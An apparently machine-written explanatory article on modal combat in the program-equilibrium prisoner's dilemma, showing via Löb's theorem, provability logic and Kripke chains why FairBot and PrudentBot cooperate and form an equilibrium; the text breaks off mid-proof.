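# FairBot and PrudentBot as a strong Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma between programs

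## Background: the game, the equilibrium and the logic

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists have used the game since the 1950s as the standard model of a conflict between individual and collective interest. In a variant known as modal combat, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. The two programs read each other's code, and each cooperates or defects according to what it can prove about the other.

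A strong Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone and the two cannot both gain by switching together. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has none. A claim from an online research forum on AI alignment is that this variant, modal combat, does have strong Nash equilibria, and that in one of them one player submits a program called FairBot and the other submits one called PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. PrudentBot adds a further test, which lets it defect against opponents that cooperate with everyone. On the forum, the claim served as an argument for modal combat, on the grounds that a good model of cooperation ought to have stable outcomes that the players would not jointly want to leave.

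### The one-shot game

In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

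Four letters stand for the four possible payoffs to a player. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. With the values 3, 2, 0 and −1 it looks like this, Row's payoff standing first in each cell:

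| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Defection is worth one point more in both cases, so Row can choose it without predicting Column's move or knowing what Column wants. This is called strict dominance: defection strictly dominates cooperation. The table is symmetrical, so the same holds for Column. With these payoffs, a player who defects gains one point but lowers the other's score by three, so when both defect they get 0 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

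The argument uses only the order of the payoffs. Their sizes matter when players randomise, because two players who each toss a coin could do better on average than two who always cooperate if the average of T and S were high enough. Here that average is 1, well below the reward of 2 for mutual cooperation.

"One-shot" means that the players meet once. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND Corporation mathematicians usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times, and the two did not always defect. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this was no evidence about what would be rational in a single play. Over many rounds a player can punish an earlier defection, and that alone may make cooperation worthwhile. The programs in modal combat meet only once, so the threat of later punishment cannot explain why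 they cooperate.

### Nash, strict and strong equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a choice for each player such that nobody gains by changing only their own choice. It is strict if anyone who changes alone does worse. The two definitions differ only when a player could switch alone and get the same payoff.

Mutual defection in the example is a strict Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 0 to −1. If P and S were equal, that player would lose nothing, and mutual defection would be a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to distinguish the two concepts, but wrongly adds that mutual defection remains the only Nash equilibrium. When P equals S, one player cooperating while the other defects is also a Nash equilibrium, because the cooperator gains nothing by switching and the defector would lose. Ties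 like this create extra equilibria, and they are common among programs because two programs with very different code may behave identically against a given opponent.

Neither definition depends on how good the outcome is for the players. Economists judge that using Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone in a group better off without making anyone in the group worse off. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no available change would be a Pareto improvement for the group of all players. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises both payoffs from 0 to 2, so mutual defection is not Pareto optimal.

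A strong Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no group of players can improve its members' payoffs by changing their choices together while everyone outside the group keeps theirs the same. The notion goes back to Robert Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959), which includes a section on "strong equilibrium points". Aumann was mainly interested in games repeated without end. The summary of a sequel, *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), describes the earlier paper's central theorem as a link between the payoffs acceptable in a single play of a game and the average payoffs at strong equilibrium points of its "supergame", which consists of many repetitions of the game. The definition does not depend on repetition, so it also applies to a one-shot game.

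"Improve" in this definition can mean either that every member of the group gains from a joint switch, or that at least one member gains and none loses. Suppose two players get 2 each in an equilibrium, but could get 2 and 3 by switching together. The equilibrium is still strong if an improvement requires everyone to gain, but not if one gainer is enough. The second meaning therefore makes strong equilibrium harder to achieve, and any equilibrium that is strong under it is also strong under the first. For a group of one, the two meanings are the same.

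In a two-player game, the only groups to check are each player alone and the two together. If neither player can gain by switching alone, the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. The two cannot improve on their situation by switching together exactly when the outcome is Pareto optimal, provided "improve" means the same thing for joint switches and for Pareto optimality. So a strong Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a Nash equilibrium with a Pareto optimal outcome. With three players there would also be three pairs to check, and even if the outcome were Pareto optimal for all three, two of them might still gain by switching together at the third's expense.

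No outcome of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma passes this test. From mutual cooperation, either player can switch alone and go from 2 to 3. If only one player cooperates, that player can switch and go from −1 to 0. From mutual defection, no single player can gain, but the two together can go from 0 to 2 each. Both gain, so mutual defection fails whichever reading of "improve" one adopts. Even when players may randomise, a player who cooperates with any positive probability would do better to defect for certain. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and the game has no strong equilibrium.

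Mutual defection is not a strong equilibrium in Aumann's sense, but an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls it the game's "only strong nash equilibrium". The entry uses "strong" to mean that a player who deviates alone can only do worse, which is the definition of a strict equilibrium. The October 2025 edition uses "strict" there, although a later section still pairs "strong" with "weak" in the old sense, and other reference works also keep the old wording.

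### From choosing actions to choosing programs

People tried to defend cooperation in the single game long before anyone considered a version played between programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this defense to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate. J. V. Howard later spelled out the reasoning. If Row and Column are much alike and face the same situation, they will reach the same answer, as two good students do when they work the same sum. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Row does better under mutual cooperation. Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality".

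Resemblance seems too weak to support the argument. Row may expect Column to reason similarly, but if Row decides at the last moment to defect, nothing in the game makes Column defect too. Column's action doesn't depend on Row's decision, so Row scores one point more by defecting, whatever Column does.

Players who can read each other's programs need not rely on this loose resemblance. Ken Binmore considered players in the form of Turing machines, which are idealised computers, that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they act, but he still rejected cooperation as irrational. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that two such copies form a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which people choose which program to submit. Any Nash equilibrium of that larger game is now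 called a program equilibrium.

The larger game is formally an ordinary game. *AI Mediators* (2025) sets out the general construction for AI agents. A player's moves are the agents they could deploy, the payoffs depend on how the chosen agents interact, and the usual solution concept is again Nash equilibrium. Payoffs in that paper may also include the cost of training or running an agent. Modal combat leaves these costs out, so a player's payoff depends only on the actions the two programs choose.

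X(Y) denotes the action that program X takes when its opponent is program Y. In the program game, Row submits a program X and Column submits a program Y, the actions are X(Y) and Y(X), and the players receive the payoffs in the corresponding cell of the table. Modal combat is the program game restricted to modal agents, which are programs whose action depends on a formula about what is provable about their opponent.

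The payoffs are the same in the program game, but the dominance argument fails. That argument varies Row's action while holding Column's action fixed. In the program game, Column's *program* is held fixed instead, and it reads Row's code, so if Row replaces X with another program Z, Column's action may change from Y(X) to Y(Z). Suppose Y cooperates with X but defects against a program that always defects. If Row submits that program, both players defect and Row gets 0 instead of the temptation payoff of 3. Whether another program could get Row more than the mutual cooperation payoff of 2 depends on how Y chooses its action, and X and Y are an equilibrium only if no program can.

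A program that recognises only its own text will defect against a cooperative opponent whose code has one extra space, and programs that run each other can fall into an endless loop. At an April 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, Barasz and colleagues developed programs that look for a mathematical proof that their opponent will cooperate, so the layout of the opponent's code does not matter. Vladimir Slepnev had already shown, in an unpublished draft, that two programs of this kind would cooperate with each other.

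### Formal proof and Peano Arithmetic

A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in a precisely specified language. Each sentence is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last sentence is the theorem. A machine can check the list line by line without interpreting the sentences.

The axioms here are those of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. PA has axioms for zero, for the step from one number to the next, for addition and multiplication, and for induction, the principle that if a property holds for zero, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for every number. PA can also be used to reason about programs, because program code is text, and text can be encoded as a number, as any computer file is. The steps of a computation are then operations on numbers, and "program X cooperates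 when its opponent is Y" becomes a sentence of arithmetic that PA may or may not prove.

Proofs are also text, so for any sentence φ, the claim that some number encodes a valid PA proof of φ can be written as a sentence of arithmetic. This sentence is usually abbreviated □φ and read as "φ is provable in PA". It is easy to confuse □φ with the claim that PA proves φ. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that the claim that PA proves φ is made from outside the theory, about what proofs exist, while □φ is a sentence of the theory itself and can appear as a line in one of its proofs.

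The box obeys three rules, and the logic of the two agents rests on them.

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. A proof is a finite object, and confirming that it is valid is a finite calculation, which PA can carry out.
2. PA proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. Put a proof of "if φ then ψ" next to a proof of φ, add one line, and the result is a proof of ψ.
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first rule again, with its justification now carried out inside PA.

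PA does not prove every instance of □φ → φ, which says that if φ is provable then φ is true, so this is not a fourth rule alongside these three. Most mathematicians accept every instance as true because they believe that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences. But the soundness of PA does not imply that PA proves every instance.

No ordinary program could fully carry out the definitions of FairBot and PrudentBot. An agent that cooperates if a proof exists, and defects if none does, would have to check infinitely many candidate proofs before it could defect. *Modal combat*, an online introduction to the subject, avoids this problem by giving each player a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a given computation will ever stop. Barasz and colleagues instead treat an agent as a formula of arithmetic with one blank for the opponent's code number. The agent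 cooperates if the completed formula is true and defects if it is false. Real programs would need a limit on the length of the proofs they look for, and Barasz and colleagues note that logicians have versions of the relevant theorems for that case. The equilibrium claim concerns the unlimited version, which is much easier to reason about.

### Löb's theorem

The theorem that makes cooperation by proof possible is from 1955 and is due to the logician M. H. Löb:

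If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

In words: if PA proves "if φ is provable then φ", then PA proves φ outright.

The proof needs one more tool, the diagonal lemma, which allows a sentence to refer to itself. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. (Programmers know a close relative of the trick in programs that print their own code.) Now suppose that PA proves □φ → φ, and use the lemma to choose a sentence L for which PA proves

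L ↔ (□L → φ).

L amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of the following lines in turn.

1. □L → □(□L → φ). One half of the equivalence is L → (□L → φ). By the first rule PA proves that this is provable, and the second rule distributes the box.
2. □L → (□□L → □φ), by the second rule again.
3. □L → □□L, by the third rule.
4. □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → φ, from line 4 and the supposition that □φ → φ.
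6. L, because line 5 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
7. □L, from line 6 by the first rule.
8. φ, from lines 5 and 7.

The supposition comes in only at line 5. Everything before that holds for any φ whatever, true or false.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it also proves. Most people find this odd at first, because the conditional seems harmless. It means only that φ is true if φ has a proof, and it gives no reason to think that φ has one. One would expect PA to prove it for every sentence, including false ones, just as an honest person might say "if I ever tell you it is raining, it is raining" without any view on the weather.

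Löb's paper, "Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin", answers a question about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Henkin had asked whether H is provable. Löb's theorem shows that it is, because PA proves □H → H as half of the equivalence. The equivalence alone seems to leave both answers open, since H is true if it has a proof and false if it has none.

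Suppose two programs each search for a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperate only if they find one. It seems equally coherent for both to cooperate or both to defect. Levine describes how Löb's theorem settles the question for two FairBots. Let φ be the sentence "both programs cooperate". One can verify in PA from the code that if φ has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate. PA therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it also proves φ. Levine, a mathematician writing for other mathematicians, calls the result "deeply surprising", and also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised proof-based games of this sort in Lean 4, a system in which a computer checks every step.

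### PA+1 and the limits of PA

Löb's theorem also limits what the agents can prove, and PrudentBot's design has to work around this limit. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, means that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction.

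The limit affects some very simple programs. DefectBot always defects, and PA proves that it defects against any opponent. If PA is consistent, the sentence "PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates" is true, but PA cannot prove it. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that PA fails to prove even one sentence would establish that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself.

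This matters when an agent must predict another's action by reasoning about the other's proof search. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists, although this is obvious from outside PA.

The remedy is PA+1, which is PA with the further axiom that PA is consistent, written ¬□⊥. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent, which the new axiom rules out. PA therefore does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, and so FairBot defects. Using PA+1 requires little extra trust, because anyone who trusts PA to prove only truths has good reason to accept the new axiom. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, and Barasz and colleagues use a sequence of further theories, PA+2, PA+3 and so on, each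 of which adds the axiom that the previous one is consistent.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. It therefore proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, so we can write "φ is provable in PA+1" as □(¬□⊥ → φ). This means that a definition that mentions both theories, such as PrudentBot's, needs only one symbol for provability.

Logicians study the box in a system called Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. Its formulas contain only letters for sentences, the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the box, with no numbers or program code. Operators like the box are called "modal", which is where modal agents and modal combat get their name. *A primer on provability logic* explains why such a simple language is enough. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its letters with sentences of arithmetic, so one can reason in whichever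 of the two is more convenient.

GL has a large practical advantage over PA because an algorithm can decide whether GL proves any given formula. No such algorithm exists for PA. The decision problem for GL is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe its worst cases are intractable, but the formulas that describe simple agents are short. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes what two modal agents do against each other, and it was fast enough to check the examples in their paper.

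## Defining the two agents and working out what they do

We can show that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other either with a short proof or by filling in a small table. Both methods depend on modal combat's restriction on the programs players may submit.

### Modal agents and rank

A modal agent acts only on what PA can prove about how its opponent acts, either against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. In the definition that Barasz and colleagues give, X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, and a fully modalized formula φ, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

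X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C).

C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, so the left side is the sentence "X cooperates with Z". The right side combines sentences about Z's actions using "and", "or", "not", "if" and the box. "Fully modalized" means that each sentence about Z is inside a box. This allows a formula like □p ∧ ¬□q but not □p ∧ ¬q.

No agent has a rank below 0, so the formula of a rank-0 agent can mention only what Z does against the agent itself. A rank-1 agent can also test Z against agents of rank 0. This ordering prevents a regress. If X's definition referred to how Z treats Y, and Y's definition referred to how Z treats X, working out a match could lead back and forth forever. Ranks are whole numbers, so references to simpler agents run out after finitely many steps. (*Modal combat* at one point uses "rank" for the number of boxes nested inside one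 another, which is a different quantity.)

The definitions use boxes partly because these agents have no direct access to their opponent's action and can only look for proofs about it. Putting a box around every sentence about the opponent also guarantees that each match has exactly one outcome. Without boxes, a match can have more than one possible outcome, or none. Suppose a copycat cooperates exactly when its opponent cooperates, with no box. When two copycats meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their definitions. When a copycat meets a contrarian, which cooperates exactly when its opponent defects, no pair of actions fits, because the copycat's definition requires the two actions to match and the contrarian's requires them to differ.

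The definition also ensures that a modal agent's action does not depend on how its opponent's code is written. If PA proves that two programs act alike against every opponent, every modal agent acts the same way against both. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own text does not meet this condition, so players cannot submit it in modal combat.

### The four agents

In pseudocode, with Z as the opponent:

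```
CooperateBot(Z):
    cooperate

DefectBot(Z):
    defect

FairBot(Z):
    if PA proves "Z cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect

PrudentBot(Z):
    if PA proves "Z cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 proves "Z defects against DefectBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The same four agents as formulas, where ⊤ is any trivially true sentence such as 0 = 0 and ⊥ is a contradiction:

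| Agent | Cooperates with Z exactly when | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot (DB) | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot (FB) | □(Z(FB) = C) | 0 |
| PrudentBot (PB) | □(Z(PB) = C) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → Z(DB) = D) | 1 |

CooperateBot's and DefectBot's formulas contain no variables, so they are trivially fully modalized. FairBot's and PrudentBot's formulas refer to themselves, which the diagonal lemma permits. PrudentBot's formula combines the same cooperation check as FairBot's with a DefectBot check, which translates "PA+1 proves φ" as □(¬□⊥ → φ).

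*Modal combat* prints PrudentBot's formula as a single box around "Z cooperates with PB and PA is consistent → Z defects against DB", with no inner brackets. By the usual convention, "and" binds more tightly than the arrow, so the printed formula describes an agent that cooperates with DefectBot. DefectBot never cooperates, so the part before the arrow is provably false and the whole conditional is provable. With brackets around "PA is consistent → Z defects against DB", the formula is equivalent to the one in the table.

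FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable, meaning that neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Each cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and PA proves only true statements.

The DefectBot check lets PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues argue that seeing this as a virtue, because FairBot rewards an opponent that trusts it, treats a mindless process as a person. They describe someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out and infect friends. The virus could have mutated into something worse but did not. One can assign payoffs so that the patient and the virus are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would repay the virus by spreading it. The example is deliberately silly, but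 it shows that an opponent whose action depends on nothing gives a player no reason to cooperate beyond what the player already cares about.

An agent of rank 0 cannot make this distinction. Barasz and colleagues prove that if X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. X's formula has a single variable, "the opponent cooperates with X". For CooperateBot, this is provably true. For FairBot, it is equivalent to "PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot", which is also provably true under the theorem's assumption. The formula therefore gets the same input in both cases, so X takes the same action. To tell the two opponents apart, an agent must look at how they treat a third agent. It can use DefectBot, because FairBot defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot does not.

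### Mutual cooperation by a Löbian circle

Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot" and B the sentence "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot". By the definitions, PA proves

- A ↔ □B
- B ↔ □A ∧ □(¬□⊥ → FB(DB) = D)

FairBot passes the DefectBot check, so the check can be removed from PrudentBot's formula when the opponent is FairBot. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → FB(DB) = D. PA also proves that each of its theorems is provable, so it proves □(¬□⊥ → FB(DB) = D), which is the DefectBot check.

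With the DefectBot check out of the way, PA proves B ↔ □A. Each agent now cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other one does. Barasz and colleagues call this a Löbian circle, and they resolve it in five lines, each of which PA proves:

1. (□B → A) ∧ (□A → B), from the definitions.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half.
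4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA proves only truths, so FairBot and PrudentBot do cooperate with each other.

Line 1 is the only fact about the two agents that the argument uses, so the argument also covers two separately written FairBots. It covers two PrudentBots as well, provided that PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot check. PrudentBot passes for the same reason FairBot does. PA+1 proves that PrudentBot's cooperation check fails against DefectBot, and hence that PrudentBot defects against it.

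Mutual defection seemed just as coherent as mutual cooperation, but Löb's theorem favours cooperation because the agents cooperate if a proof exists and defect by default. If an agent instead defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects, the same five lines show that two such agents defect against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a version with limited proof search, called CupodBot, in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, and two CupodBots also defect against each other. So programmers who want their agents to cooperate must make cooperation the action that needs a proof, even though agents that cooperate by default seem friendlier.

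### The same matches on a chain of worlds

The other method replaces proofs with a table of truth values over an endless chain of worlds w0, w1, w2 and so on. Every sentence about the agents' actions is either true or false at each world. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual at each world, and □φ is true at a world exactly when φ is true at all lower worlds.

No world is lower than w0, so every boxed sentence holds there, even □⊥. World w0 therefore represents the case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At w1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ is false at w0, so w1 represents the case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At w2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not, and so on up the chain. If PA is sound, none of these cases is real, but PA cannot rule out any of them, so it proves only what holds in all of them. PA+1 has an axiom that rules out w0, so it proves what holds from w1 on.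 PA+2 proves what holds from w2 on.

Logicians call such a structure a Kripke model. The online tutorial *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares it to the truth tables of elementary logic and suggests thinking of the worlds as levels of imagination: the match itself, the match as one player imagines it, the match as that player imagines the opponent imagining it.

On the chain, the agents' formulas become simple rules:

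- FairBot cooperates with Z at a world if Z cooperates with FairBot at all lower worlds.
- PrudentBot cooperates with Z at a world if Z cooperates with PrudentBot at all lower worlds, and Z defects against DefectBot at all lower worlds other than w0.

w0 is exempt because the condition ¬□⊥ in PrudentBot's formula is false there, which makes the conditional true whatever Z does.

We can now fill in the table from the top down, because each entry depends only on entries in the lines above it, which belong to lower worlds.

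| World | FB(DB) | FB(PB) | PB(FB) | PB(CB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | C | C | C | C |
| w1 | D | C | C | C |
| w2 | D | C | C | D |
| w3 and above | D | C | C | D |

At w0 all four entries are C, because w0 has no lower worlds at which a condition could fail. FairBot defects against DefectBot from w1 on, because DefectBot defects at w0.

FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with each other at w0. At w1, each cooperates because the other cooperated at w0. PrudentBot's DefectBot check has nothing to examine until w2, where it examines w1. FairBot defects against DefectBot at w1, so it passes the check. Nothing changes at higher worlds, so both agents cooperate at every world, which agrees with the proof that PA alone can establish their cooperation.

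CooperateBot always passes the cooperation check. At w1 it also passes the DefectBot check, since w0 does not count. At w2 and all higher worlds, this check includes w1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects. The table therefore implies that PA+2 can prove this defection and PA+1 cannot. Barasz and colleagues also derive it in PA+2.

The action that persists up the chain is the agent's real action. The low worlds are scenarios in which PA or one of its extensions is inconsistent, and anyone who trusts PA believes that all these theories are consistent. In their announcement of the paper, Barasz and colleagues likewise evaluate each outcome in the model where PA is consistent, PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PrudentBot's cooperation with CooperateBot at w0 and w1 is therefore not its real action, because those scenarios are not actual.

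### Why the DefectBot check uses PA+1

Suppose a programmer simplifies PrudentBot so that both checks use PA. The resulting agent, which we can call WeakPrudentBot (WPB), has the formula

WPB(Z) = C ↔ □(Z(WPB) = C) ∧ □(Z(DB) = D).

On the chain, this removes the exemption for w0. WeakPrudentBot cooperates at a world only if Z defects against DefectBot at all lower worlds, including w0. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at w0, and so the match between them goes like this:

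| World | FB(DB) | WPB(FB) | FB(WPB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | C | C | C |
| w1 | D | D | C |
| w2 | D | D | D |
| w3 and above | D | D | D |

WeakPrudentBot defects against FairBot from w1 on because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at w0. One world later, FairBot defects in response, so each player gets 0 instead of 2. WeakPrudentBot even defects against copies of itself, because it also cooperates with DefectBot at w0 and so fails its own test.

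Duclaux and colleagues explain that FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. So even though FairBot behaves exactly as WeakPrudentBot requires, WeakPrudentBot rejects it, only because PA cannot prove that it behaves this way.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposes a new way to define FairBot. In the discussion that followed, its author expressed surprise that even the defection against DefectBot needed an assumption of consistency. The same discussion contained a proposal for a new PrudentBot that did not test opponents against DefectBot, but the author concluded that the need for consistency seemed to rule out that design. PrudentBot must work out FairBot's defection at a lower world than the one where the match takes place, so consistency would have to be assumed at both worlds.

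PA+1 is the weakest theory in the sequence that works for FairBot, but a designer could choose a stronger one. Consider a variant of FairBot that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates:

F₂(Z) = C ↔ □□(Z(F₂) = C).

This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. Against DefectBot, it cooperates at w0 and w1 and defects from w2 on. PrudentBot's DefectBot check exempts only w0, so F₂ fails it by cooperating at w1. PrudentBot therefore defects, and F₂ ends up defecting as well. If the check used PA+2, it would exempt w1 too, and the two would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that a stronger theory in this check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it less safe. PrudentBot's safety comes from the cooperation check, which stays in PA.

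F₂ is also a counterexample to a conjecture in the online post *Is there only one FairBot?*, which suggests that any rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself may be FairBot in another form. F₂ has rank 0 and both properties, but its formula is not equivalent to FairBot's, and PrudentBot treats the two differently.

### Why each match has exactly one outcome

The chain shows why boxes prevent the trouble that the copycat and the contrarian ran into. An agent's action at a world depends only on what happens at lower worlds. Every boxed sentence holds at w0, which fixes the actions there. Those actions fix the actions at w1, the actions at w0 and w1 together fix the actions at w2, and so on. Filling in the table therefore never requires a choice or leads to a contradiction, so there is exactly one way to do it.

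*Modal combat* illustrates the difference by pairing FairBot with an agent that cooperates exactly when PA does *not* prove that its opponent cooperates. These are the copycat and the contrarian with boxes added. At w0 FairBot cooperates and its opponent defects. At w1 both defect. From w2 on, FairBot defects and its opponent cooperates, because FairBot's defection at w1 makes its cooperation no longer provable. The match now has an outcome, which it lacked without boxes, and FairBot gets the temptation payoff.

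The general result is the fixed-point theorem of provability logic. Let φ(p) be a formula in which p occurs only inside boxes. Then there is a formula ψ that does not contain p and for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). This ψ is called a fixed point of φ, and any two fixed points are provably equivalent. *A primer on provability logic* adds that this uniqueness holds among all sentences of arithmetic, not just those that the language of GL can express, and that a computer program can find ψ from φ.

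To apply the theorem to a match, we substitute one agent's formula into the other's. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". FairBot's formula makes p equivalent to □(PB(FB) = C), and putting in PrudentBot's formula gives

p ↔ □(□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → FB(DB) = D)).

FB(DB) = D is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so the conditional in the inner brackets becomes ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥, which is trivially true. That leaves p ↔ □□p, whose fixed point is ⊤. FairBot therefore cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA proves it. For PrudentBot against CooperateBot, the substitution gives □□⊥, which holds at w0 and w1 and fails from w2 on, as in the table.

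The FairBot in *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* follows a condition due to James Payor. It cooperates if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, then my opponent cooperates". This condition has the same fixed point as FairBot's, so the two define the same agent, as *Is there only one FairBot?* also observes. Payor's condition seems weaker, since it requires the opponent to cooperate only on an assumption. To see that it implies FairBot's condition, suppose it holds at some world. At w0 the agent's cooperation counts as provable, so the opponent must cooperate there. That makes the agent cooperate at w1, so its cooperation still counts as provable, and the opponent must cooperate at w1 too. The same step applies at each later world below the starting one, so the opponent must cooperate at all of them, which is FairBot's condition.

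The table has infinitely many worlds, but a computer needs to fill in only a few. Once a boxed sentence fails at some world, it fails at all higher ones, so it can change only once, from true to false. The truth values of the boxed sentences at one world also determine their values at the next, so if none changes from one world to the next, none will ever change again. A match whose formulas contain N boxed sentences therefore settles by wN. This means a computer can calculate an agent's real action, even though the agent's definition refers to an infinite search for proofs.

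Barasz and Herreshoff's program does this calculation without searching for proofs. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues), a shorter version of the same work, describes it as a Haskell program. The paper also notes that for any two of the agents it defines, some theory PA+n can decide how they act against each other. PA+2 is enough for every match among CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot.

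### The sixteen outcomes

In the remaining matches, CooperateBot and DefectBot ignore their opponents. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because its cooperation check fails from w1 on. The lines below give the full results with the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each line lists the action and payoff of the agent on the left first.

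| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (−1, 3) | C, C (2, 2) | C, D (−1, 3) |
| **DefectBot** | D, C (3, −1) | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) | D, D (0, 0) |
| **FairBot** | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C (3, −1) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |

FairBot and PrudentBot get the same payoffs against these four opponents, except that PrudentBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and FairBot gets 2. *Modal combat* concludes that PrudentBot "dominates" FairBot, which is true for these four opponents but not for modal agents in general. Against F₂, the variant with two boxes, FairBot reaches mutual cooperation and gets 2, while PrudentBot reaches mutual defection and gets 0. The test that lets PrudentBot exploit CooperateBot also makes it defect against some opponents that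 would have cooperated.

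## Checking that neither player gains by switching alone

Suppose Row submits FairBot and Column submits PrudentBot. The two agents cooperate, so each player gets R, which is 2 in the running example. The only higher payoff is T, and a player gets T only by defecting while the opponent cooperates. Row could therefore gain by switching only if some agent exploits PrudentBot, and Column could gain only if some agent exploits FairBot.

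### Why no opponent exploits FairBot or PrudentBot

Let Z be any opponent, and suppose that FairBot cooperates with it.

1. By FairBot's definition, PA proves the sentence "Z cooperates with FairBot".
2. PA is sound, so the sentence is true.
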